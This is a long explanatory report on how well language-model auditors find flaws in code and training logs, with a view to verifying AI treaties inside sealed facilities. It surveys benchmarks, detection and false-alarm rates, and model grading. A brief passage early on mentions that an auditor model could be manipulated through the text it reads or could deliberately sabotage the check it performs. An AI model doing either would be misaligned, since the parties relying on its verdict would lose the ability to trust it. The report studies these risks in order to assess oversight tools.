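# How reliably language models audit large codebases and machine-learning training logs

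## What is an AI auditor asked to do, and how is its accuracy measured?

An AI auditor is a language model that uses search and execution tools to examine code or records and judge whether they comply with a rule. Software firms already use such systems to review code changes and look for security flaws. Researchers who study how states could verify agreements on AI have proposed using them to check that a company or government keeps to a limit on AI development, without revealing its code to the other side. Most measurements of accuracy come from code review and searches for security flaws, so anyone assessing AI auditors for treaty verification has to extrapolate from those results.

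Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than a fixed amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Each side declares its training runs, but the code and logs that would confirm a declaration are secrets that neither will give to a rival. The inspected party therefore loads its code and logs into a sealed computing facility that both sides have examined. An AI auditor reads them there and sends the relying party, which will act on the result, a one-word verdict: compliant, violation or unsure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a similar arrangement, in which confidential data stay inside the monitored facility and only a disclosure in a pre-agreed format leaves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher,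 2026) proposes that an AI screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, possibly along with their experiment logs and research documents, and output only what bears on compliance.

The reasons to use a model instead of human inspectors are volume and secrecy. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if it samples sparsely. Human inspectors could not read that much, and they would remember what they read. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data, are a partial alternative. They suit exact mathematical statements, but Rowstron (2026) argues in *Agentic Witnessing* that they are a poor fit for questions such as whether a codebase implements the algorithm its documentation describes. The paper proposes a sealed model auditor that answers only true, false, unsure or error.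 Scher notes that a model in this role might lack the skill, be manipulated through the text it reads, or deliberately sabotage the check.

In the treaty case, the auditor must determine whether the code contains anything forbidden, whether it matches what its owner declared, and what the training run actually did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out roughly corresponding requirements for any check on declared computing: confirming that models and their outputs arose as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. It adds the task of ruling out undeclared computing. An auditor of code and logs can give only limited help with this, because a hidden data centre leaves no trace in the files that the inspected party chose to submit.

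### One audit, step by step

An inspected party might declare a training run just under the limit, then continue training the same model in a second job labelled "evaluation". The auditor is a language model that works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Rowstron's design has three tools, which list files, search the repository and read a file. The inspected party can cap their use, for example at 50 calls per question. Other harnesses also let the auditor run programs.

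The auditor first lists the repository's directories and picks out those that look relevant, such as ones containing training scripts, configuration files or the programs that launch jobs. If it trusts the label on a folder called "evaluation", it can miss relevant code inside. Next it searches for code that updates a model's weights or resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. A search for the word "train" will miss the training function if the programmer gave it another name. The auditor then reads some of the files it found, and it may open the launcher but skip the configuration file that sets the number of training steps.

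The auditor then forms the hypothesis that the second job loads the first job's final checkpoint and continues training. It can go wrong here even with every relevant line in view, perhaps by believing a comment that calls the job a debugging aid. To test the hypothesis, it runs code. It might start the launcher with a toy model and see whether the weights change, or calculate the FLOP from the training log. This log is the record of settings, data, loss, throughput, checkpoints and hardware readings that a run leaves behind. The test is uninformative if a library is missing from the sealed facility or if the toy settings bypass the relevant branch of the code. Finally, the auditor writes its report. Even if it has noticed the second job, it may describe the job as an odd configuration, grade the issue as minor and return "compliant".

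*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study of security review at Airbnb, sorts failures in a similar way: the agent does not look in the right place, looks there but reasons incorrectly, or makes a valid observation in a form that nobody can act on. These failures have different remedies, but a single detection figure does not distinguish between them.

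Models can make simple errors in the final step. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models to judge short modules of hardware design code without tools, giving the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model's explanation reached the opposite conclusion from its verdict. Mahmud also found that models repeatedly raised false alarms because they misapplied rules of the programming language, invented requirements that the specification did not contain, or objected to constructs that the language permits.

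A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At roughly ten tokens a line, five million lines of code come to fifty million tokens, so an AI auditor has to read a large codebase in pieces and choose what to keep in view. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded up to 225 million input tokens for a single project when a scanning system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model. One such system, RepoAudit, starts from chosen points in the program, follows the functions that call or are called from there, and reports a flaw when the path reaches a dangerous operation. If it cuts a path short, it can miss a flaw, or raise a false alarm because the safety check is in a function it did not read. Li and colleagues attributed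 861 of 5,896 false warnings from model-based and conventional scanners to this kind of truncated context.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

Suppose an auditor examines 200 repositories, of which 20 contain a violation and 180 are clean. It flags 14 of the repositories with a violation and 9 of the clean ones.

| | Auditor flags | Auditor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation present | 14 | 6 | 20 |
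| Clean | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 23 | 177 | 200 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real violations that the auditor reports, which is 14 of 20 (70%) in the table. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 180 (5%). Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 14 of 23 (61%). The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a violation, here 20 of 200 (10%). The detection rate is calculated only from cases with violations, and the false alarm rate only from clean cases. Precision depends on both kinds of case, so it changes with the base rate even if the auditor does not change.

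None of these measures can replace the others, because an auditor can do well on one and badly on another. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of faulty modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool. Graders judged 78.0% of its comments useful, a looser standard than precision, but the tool found 8.1% of the known defects.

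Most studies of code review and vulnerability finding report precision per finding, where a finding is one specific problem that the auditor reports. A treaty needs the false alarm rate per case, because the relying party acts on a verdict about a whole repository or training run. Precision per finding does not determine this rate. Suppose two auditors each report 100 findings across the 200 repositories, 60 right and 40 wrong, so both have a precision of 60%. If the first auditor's 40 errors are all in 4 clean repositories, it has wrongly flagged 2% of the clean repositories. If the second auditor's errors are spread over 40 clean repositories, it has wrongly flagged 22%. Errors in repositories with a real violation would not add to the false alarm rate. To compute the rate, a study must include clean cases and count how many the auditor flags. Pereira and colleagues could not compute it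 because all their test cases contain a defect.

An audit also needs a rule for turning findings into a verdict, and the choice of rule can change detection and false-alarm rates more than a change of model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested auditors on small Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. One auditor, a stronger model from the same vendor, read each program eight times. When only findings it graded as blocking counted, it flagged about 4% of defective programs and 3.3% of correct ones. When any finding counted, the rates for the same readings were 59.1% and 34.0%.

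The wording of the task also affects the measured error rates. Dong had another auditor, gpt-5.6-terra, check scientific code, at first giving it the whole research problem as the task description. Over eight readings, it flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. When Dong reworded the task to name only the step the program was meant to perform, the figures for the same code fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its harness, instructions and decision rule. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, applies this to audits inside sealed hardware, where a verdict means that this audit, under this configuration, gave this result. A developer who can choose the configuration could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises relying parties to prescribe the configuration themselves.

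### Where the right answers come from

Scoring an auditor requires ground truth, a set of answers treated as correct. One common source is the comments that human reviewers left on past code changes. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from public projects and kept only those with at least two substantive human comments and little sign of AI-written review. These comments are realistic because engineers wrote them during real work, but they include only what a reviewer noticed and thought worth writing down.

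Lists of issues taken from human code reviews omit many valid ones. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues from the original reviews of 200 pull requests. Six models then proposed more, and 80 experienced engineers checked the proposals, which brought the list to 1,505. The longer list probably still favours the five models tested on it, since all five helped to write it. When nobody extends the list, a valid comment that no human reviewer made counts as an error. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments matched no human comment. Counting all of these as errors would give a precision of 8%, but the study found that roughly 40% of them pointed to meaningful quality issues.

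Later fixes give more reliable evidence of what an auditor should have found. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri start from vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and repaired, and reason that each flaw must be present in the code just before its repair and absent just after. This gave them 49 test cases in which the agent searches a repository and 40 in which it reviews the change that introduced the flaw. Pereira and colleagues similarly trace repairs in open-source projects back to the original change. Such test sets omit flaws that nobody has found yet, so a model that reports one gets no credit. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also excluded flaws spread over several changes from the change-review set, for example where one change adds vulnerable code that is switched off and another switches it on. A state that wanted to hide a violation would have good reason to split it up this way.

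The remaining option is to plant errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 150 planted errors, five in each of 30 documents or programs, and notes that they are not an exhaustive list of the defects present. Planting gives exact answers and any number of cases. It would also be the main source of test cases for a treaty auditor, since there is no archive of past treaty violations. However, planted errors can be too easy to find. Mahmud compared real bugs, written by code-generating models, with artificial ones in the same 42 hardware designs. The twelve reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that its author produced to look right. Code that a determined state has disguised could be harder still to audit, but Mahmud's comparison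 does not test that.

Faulty labels distort the scores from any of these sources. Mahmud found that six supposedly buggy modules behaved correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses in the original set of 120. Dong found the opposite error when reading every flag on supposedly clean reports and datasets. Some flags pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while building the test, so a false alarm rate from such a set partly reflects mistakes in the set itself.

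### Grading by a second model

Auditors report findings as free text, so someone has to decide whether each one describes the same problem as the reference answer. When there are thousands of findings, researchers usually have another language model do this grading. They check its decisions against people's, often with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kumar reports a kappa of 0.75 for the grader in *SWE-PRBench*, and 0.616 in a check with a second grading model. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model's yes-or-no decisions on whether code broke explicit requirements matched the majority of human experts 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710.

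These figures are adequate for comparing tools but are weaker evidence of an absolute error rate. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash grade the same review comments. The three models ranked the systems similarly but gave them different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who also used a model as grader, warn that the grader's accuracy limits how much can be concluded from any resulting figure.

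Scoring whole verdicts avoids most of this, because a program can compare "violation" with the known answer. But a verdict can be right for the wrong reason, so Mahmud audited the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections. Two models graded the explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a human checked those labelled false. Across all twelve reviewers, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

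## How many of the problems in a code change do models notice?

Reviewing a single code change is easier than auditing a whole repository because the reviewer knows where to look. A pull request shows the edited lines (the diff) and describes their purpose, and colleagues comment on it before someone merges it into the main code. In published tests, the better models found roughly a fifth to a third of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In one large test on bugs that human reviewers had missed, a specialised tool found about half.

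### Issues that human reviewers raised

In March 2026, Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the 350 pull requests in *SWE-PRBench*. Each model received a fixed prompt and an instruction to report four to six issues. GPT-5.2 then graded the models' comments by comparing them with those of the human reviewers. It marked a comment as confirmed if a human had raised the same problem, plausible if the comment was correct but matched no human comment, and fabricated if the comment was wrong or referred to code that was not in the prompt.

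Given only the diff and a short summary, the models found 21.0% to 31.2% of the issues that humans had flagged. Kumar's abstract gives the range as 15–31%, but no model in the results falls below 21%. The last three columns below give a composite quality score for three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Issues found, diff only | Comments fabricated, average | Score, diff only | Score, with file context | Score, with full context |
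|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 34.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 35.3% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 25.1% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
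| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 35.3% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

None of these is among the strongest models of autumn 2026. The models also probably never saw some of the problems they missed, because Kumar's prompts included at most four files and allotted 800 to 1,200 tokens to the diff. The median pull request in the dataset changes six files and adds 158 lines, or roughly 1,600 tokens.

The evidence that the grader is reliable comes from 30 of its decisions, ten from each of three categories, which Kumar relabelled without seeing the grader's answers. Kumar and the grader agreed on 25 of them (83.3%). With three equally common categories, they would agree on a third by chance. Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75. Because the sample is so small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere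 from about 0.5 to 0.9.

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates with an earlier generation of models. Its benchmark, SWR-Bench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. In half of them, a reviewer's suggestion led the developer to change the code. The other half are "clean", meaning the review led to no such change and the researchers found no later fix for a fault the reviewers had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the changes from the review records, and graduate students checked them.

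Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in an open-source tool called PR-Review, had the best balance of detection and precision. It found 23.2% of the known issues, with a precision of 16.7%. GPT-4o in the same tool found 27.8%, with a precision of 14.1%. Repeated runs of one model often found different issues.

Detection varied much more between kinds of issue than between leading models. On average, PR-Review found 54.6% of the needed changes to program logic, 13.0% of those to comments and names, and 4.4% of those to layout. A treaty violation would be in what the code does, so the logic figure is the most relevant. However, finding a disguised training job is a different task from finding a faulty calculation, and the disguised job may run without any error. Zeng and colleagues could have used SWR-Bench's clean half to calculate a false alarm rate per case, but they reported precision per finding instead.

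### Correct comments that match nothing

Gaps in the human review comments distort precision most, because Zeng and colleagues counted every unmatched model comment as an error. By that count, about 220 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's roughly 1,320 comments in PR-Review were right and 1,100 were wrong, a precision of 16.7%. If roughly 40% of the unmatched comments were valid, as in the ChatGPT comparison described earlier, precision would be about 50%.

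The effect on the detection rate is less direct. In Kumar's test, a correct but unmatched comment can lower the rate only by using up one of the four to six comments the model was told to make. Many human comments also express preferences on which competent engineers differ. Kumar suggests, based on older literature, that a second human reviewer would raise 50–70% of the listed issues, but did not measure this. The models' 21–31% should be compared with a human rate of this kind, since no reviewer would match the whole list.

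A list that leaves out problems the reviewers overlooked can also overstate the share of problems a model finds, because the model may struggle with those same problems. A low score on such a list is therefore good evidence that a model would not reproduce a human review, but weaker evidence about the share of all real problems it would find.

### Whether more context helps

All eight models Kumar tested scored lower with full context (the diff plus surrounding code and outlines of the tests) than with the diff alone. Kumar calls the decline monotonic, but both Mistral models scored slightly higher with full context than with file context. The score combines detection, precision and actionable wording, with deductions for fabrication and repetition, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model found fewer issues. Kumar reports each model's detection rate only for the diff-only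 version.

Kumar attributes the decline to "attention dilution", in which a model gives the changed lines less weight when other text surrounds them. Kumar acknowledges that length alone is an unlikely cause, because the full-context prompt is only 500 tokens longer than the diff-only one. The results by type of issue fit the dilution explanation poorly. Dilution should lower scores most when the evidence is in the changed lines, but on those pull requests Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 with the diff alone and 0.19 with file context. On issues that depend on surrounding code, where the extra material should have helped, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The comparison is imperfect because Kumar added less material to the pull requests whose issues were visible in the diff.

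The design of the prompts suggests two other explanations. The added code comes from before the change, so a model reads both the old and new versions of the same lines and may criticise the wrong one. The added code may also have displaced part of the diff. Kumar allotted it 400 to 800 tokens, but the whole prompt grew by only 200 tokens between the diff-only and file-context versions. Kumar proposes adding markers to separate changed lines from unchanged ones, which would at least test whether the models confuse the two.

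A treaty auditor would search for its own context, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Zeng and colleagues compared a plain prompt with an agent that could explore the repository and run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's detection rate rose from 14.3% with the plain prompt to 22.7% with the agent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 21.3% to 19.1%.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a harder kind of problem. The benchmark contains 72 sets of changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Human reviewers had identified 79 design trade-offs in them, such as a choice between speed and responsiveness. OpenCode, a general coding agent, found 23.6% of the trade-offs with a precision of 13.6%, counting partial matches as half. Adding the eight most similar emails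 from past reviews to its prompt raised detection to 24.9% and precision to 18.3%. The researchers' own system, DesignLore, organises past decisions by the code situation that prompted them, and it found 41.1% of the trade-offs with a precision of 18.9%. Its largest gain came from a step that makes the agent plan its review and check each suspicion against the current code. These results suggest that how context is selected and checked matters more than how much of it the agent gets.

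### Bugs that human reviewers missed

Sashiko is an open-source review system for the Linux kernel, built by Google engineers and now owned by the Linux Foundation. It reads proposed changes, called patches, as they arrive on public mailing lists. According to the Linux Foundation's documentation, *sashiko 0.2.5*, separate stages examine a patch's purpose, execution flow, memory use, locking, security and hardware access. Later stages merge the findings and discard those that fail a check against the code. In a reply in the thread *Stop false review statements* (2026), Sashiko's developer Roman Gushchin says the review is divided this way because a model that has spotted a memory leak tends to overlook locking errors in the same patch. He says Sashiko uses an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch, more than a thousand times the length of Kumar's longest prompts.

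*Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes Gushchin's announcement of the tool, which describes a test on 1,000 recent kernel fixes. Each fix had a "Fixes:" tag, a line that names the earlier change that introduced the bug. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the set, since each had reached the main code. Gushchin did not filter the set, and he notes that some of the bugs, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see by reading code. A couple of months earlier, the detection rate had been in the low 30s percent. He credits the rise to better models, prompts and review procedure.

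This test complements Kumar's because it contains only issues that human reviewers missed, so the 53% does not show that Sashiko would also find the issues that humans do raise. Sashiko running on GPT-5.6 Luna found 36.3% of the design trade-offs that Zhou and colleagues collected, with a precision of 15.1%. The 53% may also be somewhat too high if Gemini had seen some of the fixes in training, or if the developers had tuned their prompts on the same bugs.

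Companies that sell review tools publish detection rates for their own products, but these are weak evidence of error rates because the seller picks the test cases, configures the competing products, decides what counts as a match and has little reason to publish an unfavourable result. Gushchin also measured his own tool, so his figure calls for some of the same caution. It is more informative than the sellers' figures because Sashiko's code, prompts and benchmark program are public, and the kernel maintainers who receive its reviews dispute them publicly.

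### The dispute over Sashiko's false alarms

Every change in Gushchin's test contains a bug, so the test cannot measure how often Sashiko objects to correct code. In his announcement, Gushchin acknowledges that false positives are "much harder" to measure and asks for a vetted set of faultless changes. Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that the kernel has any perfect commits, and Gushchin (2026) agreed in the thread *Introduce Sashiko* that this is why the problem is so hard. The Linux Foundation's documentation puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range", but this estimate is based on "limited manual reviews", and the documentation describes most of the false positives as a grey zone.

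Maintainers' experience has been less favourable. Stoakes found Sashiko noisier than an earlier set of review prompts running on Claude, though he planned to fix bugs it found in his own patches. In *Stop false review statements* (May 2026), another maintainer, Kozlowski, objected in much stronger terms to Sashiko's false positives and misleading comments.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, recounts an exchange between Stoakes and Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko mandatory in memory-management review. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that identified a real bug, so the share of individual comments that were correct could be lower.

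The blog post covers 466 findings from 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If Morton's 60% applied to these reviews, the share of correct findings could be anywhere from 26% to 82%. The low figure assumes that each successful review contained only one correct finding and the unsuccessful ones contained none. The high figure assumes that every finding in the successful reviews was correct and that each unsuccessful review contained only one wrong finding. Morton's estimate is therefore compatible both with the documentation's claim of under 20% false positives and with most of the tool's findings being wrong.

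The findings were sorted by subject but not checked for correctness. About 9% concerned bugs already in the surrounding code before the patch. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. Such a finding can be true and still burden a programmer who did not cause the problem. An auditor checking whether a particular training run broke a rule could make a similar mistake by reporting a real irregularity from another run.

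Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, partly checked whether Sashiko's reviews were correct. For 49 of 100 recent reviews, their system wrote a program that triggered the reported crash. The other 51 were not necessarily wrong, since some bugs need special hardware or cause no crash. Maintainers' replies are weaker evidence. Maintainers answered 21.2% of Sashiko's emails and confirmed 9.3% of its reports, but more than half of all kernel patches also received no response over the past year.

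For a treaty, Morton's per-review figure is the relevant one. If any finding led to a verdict of "violation", a 60% hit rate would mean that four in ten accusations were unfounded. The share of unfounded accusations would probably be higher in practice, because treaty violations should be much rarer than bugs in kernel patches.

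## How many known vulnerabilities do models find in a whole codebase?

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. In most 2026 tests where a model had to search a whole repository, the best models found between a fifth and two thirds of the known or planted flaws. When the tests also included repaired code, the models that found the most flaws usually raised many false alarms in that code.

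A repository is harder to audit than a single function because the evidence is spread across files. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a Python function that publishes draft records. The function checks the user's permission first, so it looks safe on its own. But the check only tests whether the user may publish in general, not whether they may publish this draft, and a policy in another file lets anyone publish. To see the flaw, an auditor has to read that policy and notice that neighbouring functions name the draft in their checks.

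In general, the auditor must trace a path from an entry point, where outside input reaches the program, to a critical operation, where the program does something unsafe or omits a check. The disguised "evaluation" job described earlier would require the same kind of tracing.

### Searching for one flaw

In September 2026, researchers at Cisco and two universities tested 27 models on 500 real flaws from 290 open-source repositories. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the repository and a generic description of one class of weakness, but no hint about where the flaw is. It can run 15 read-only commands and must then name the files that contain the flaw. The correct files are those the maintainers changed to fix the flaw, excluding tests and documentation.

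The benchmark scores each answer with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both counted in files. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting did best, with an average F1 of 0.229 out of 1. F1 penalises incomplete lists, so this average understates how often the model was partly right. It named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks and at least one right file in another 26%. In 48% it named only wrong files, and in the remaining 16% it named no files. For 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

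The small command budget probably lowered these scores. Across all models, 32.3% of imperfect attempts ended because the model ran out of commands before answering, and models that used more of their commands tended to score higher. But GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer much more often than no answer.

Scores were also much lower for larger repositories. The average F1 across all models was 0.598 for repositories under 100 KB and 0.058 for those over 10 MB. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a July test on flaws that AI systems had first discovered, also found that larger programs were harder. Its ten models found a median of 31% of the flaws in C programs, even counting a flaw as found if any of four attempts caught it. A codebase of five million lines would be far larger than most repositories in these tests.

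*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) shows where agents go wrong in tracing a vulnerability's path from entry point to critical operation. It covers 184 published security advisories from 23 popular repositories. Ji and colleagues broke these down into 408 paths and recorded the file and line of every step, including both ends. Two reviewers checked every path independently, with a kappa of 0.87, and a third settled disagreements. The agent receives the advisory's title and description, which indicate the kind of flaw to look for. To score, it must place both ends of a path within five lines of the recorded locations.

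Ji and colleagues tested three large models in three harnesses on the 31 advisories with the longest paths. In OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7 of the 31 (22.6%), the best result of any combination, while MiniMax-M3 found 5 and GLM-5.2 found 2 (6.5%). Each model found 5 in MiniSWE and 3 or 4 in Claude Code. Differences this small could be due to chance. They tested none of the leading closed models, so the results do not show what the strongest auditors of late 2026 could do.

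The failures were spread along the whole path:

| Result of a failed attempt | Share of 347 failures |
|---|---|
| Reached neither of the right files | 26.8% |
| Reached at least one right file, but not the right lines | 29.7% |
| Found the critical operation but not the entry point | 23.1% |
| Found the entry point but not the critical operation | 9.2% |
| Gave no usable finding | 11.2% |

Even when given part of the answer, the agents usually failed to find the rest. When Ji and colleagues supplied the critical operation, the best agent found 18.6% of the entry points. When they supplied the entry point, the best agent found 30.2% of the critical operations. Some of these failures may be due to the strict scoring, which gives no credit to an agent that understands the flaw but points to a line ten lines away. A treaty verdict would not need such exact locations, but an auditor that never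 opens the right file would still miss the violation.

### The paired test

A high detection rate means little if the auditor would have flagged the code even without the vulnerability. The paired test therefore gives the auditor two versions of the same code, one from just before a security fix and one from just after. The auditor passes only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

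Suppose a model flags 90% of the code it sees, regardless of what the code does. Given 100 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable version and its fixed version, it flags 90 of the vulnerable versions and 90 of the fixed ones, so its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 90%. Half of its 180 reports are correct, which gives a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.64. If it decides on each version independently, it will on average flag both versions in 81 pairs, neither in 1, only the vulnerable version in 9, and only the fixed version in 9. It therefore gets only 9 pairs right. A model that flagged everything would get no pairs right, but its F1 would be higher, at 0.67.

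More generally, a model that flags each version with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and the same share backwards. Subtracting the second share from the first therefore gives zero for any model that cannot tell the versions apart, however often it flags code. This difference also equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026), a September preprint, applied this test to single C and C++ functions. The table compares four of its models, on 1,000 pairs, with the imaginary model that flags 90% of everything.

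| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% at random | 90.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same F1, but Grok 4.3 gets more than twice as many pairs right. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 rose with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and was almost unrelated to the share of pairs it got right (0.16). For 37 of the 68 models in the full study, the difference between correct and backwards pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the models also gave both versions the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. Cichoń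 and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend mainly on the text the two versions share and hardly at all on the fix.

The test is hard partly because some of these functions cannot be judged without the rest of the program. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well humans do on them. Fixed code is also harder to recognise as clean than most clean code, because it handles the same risky input as the flawed version and often differs by only a few lines. False alarm rates on ordinary code could be much lower. But a treaty auditor would have to make some equally close distinctions, such as telling a genuine evaluation job from a training job labelled as an evaluation.

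Models that search whole repositories have the same problem. Priyanshu and colleagues repeated each of their 500 tasks on the patched repository, where the correct response was to name no file.

| System | F1 on vulnerable repositories | Fixed repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 72.1% |
| Antares-3B, trained for this task | 0.223 | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 41.8% |
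| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.091 | 25.2% |
| Semgrep, a conventional scanner | 0.086 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 13.2% |

GPT-5.5 named at least one file in 84% of the vulnerable repositories. It also did so in 72% of the fixed ones at its highest effort setting and 81% at its default setting. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.5 had flagged a repository would therefore know very little about whether the recorded flaw was there.

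These false alarm rates are approximate. Some alarms may be correct reports of unrecorded flaws of the same class. The benchmark also counts a run that ends without an answer as a correct "clean" verdict, which makes the rates too low for models that run out of commands. Neither problem changes the main pattern that the models best at finding flaws were mostly poor at recognising when a flaw was no longer there.

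### What access to the repository adds

Sun and Meng's benchmark, RepoPairBench, contains 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions, each with the full repository as it stood at the time. The auditor is told which function to judge, so it only has to gather evidence for a verdict and doesn't have to find the suspicious code.

Their system, DREA, divides this work between two models. A planner forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong and asks for specific evidence, such as where the program checks permissions. A cheaper model, the explorer, searches the repository and returns a short summary of what it found. The planner then revises its hypothesis and asks again, typically for about ten rounds, before giving a verdict. In July 2026, Sun and Meng compared DREA with three simpler arrangements, using DeepSeek-V3.2 in each:

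| What DeepSeek-V3.2 worked with | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 39% | 32% | 19% |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| The repository, searched by one agent | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| The repository, searched through DREA | 80% | 45% | 42% |

Letting a single agent search the repository raised detection by 34 percentage points compared with showing it only the function, but also raised false alarms by 32 points, so the agent became only slightly better at telling the versions apart. DREA avoided most of the false alarms. Sun and Meng attribute this to the planner reading filtered evidence instead of hundreds of thousands of tokens of raw code. They acknowledge that the explorer is a different model, which may account for part of the gain. With GPT-5.2 as planner, DREA detected 53% of the flaws, with a false alarm rate of 28%. With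 GLM-4.7, the figures were 59% and 38%.

The models did worst on flaws that consist of missing code. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA got about 70% of pairs right in two classes where untrusted data flows visibly into an unsafe operation. On one class of access-control flaw, no model got more than 20% right. Each class contains at most 13 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference still matters for treaties, because missing code would also violate some treaty rules, such as a rule that every training run must be logged.

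Sun and Meng also checked whether the auditor flagged the vulnerable version for the right reason. They asked GPT-4.1 whether the auditor's explanation matched the official description of each flaw and its fix. Two security researchers reviewed 50 of these judgements, and one agreed with 96% of them and the other with 94%. Sun and Meng call correct detections with the wrong explanation "lucky hits". With DREA, these made up 55% of DeepSeek-V3.2's correct detections, 46% of GLM-4.7's and 32% of GPT-5.2's.

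Counting only the flaws that the models explained correctly removes most of the difference between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 flaws and GPT-5.2 only 53, but each correctly explained 36. GLM-4.7 correctly explained 32. The grading accepted only the documented flaw, so some explanations marked wrong may describe other real flaws. In a treaty audit, a relying party that received only the word "violation" could not tell whether the model had flagged it for the right reason.

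### Finding a flaw and reproducing a described one

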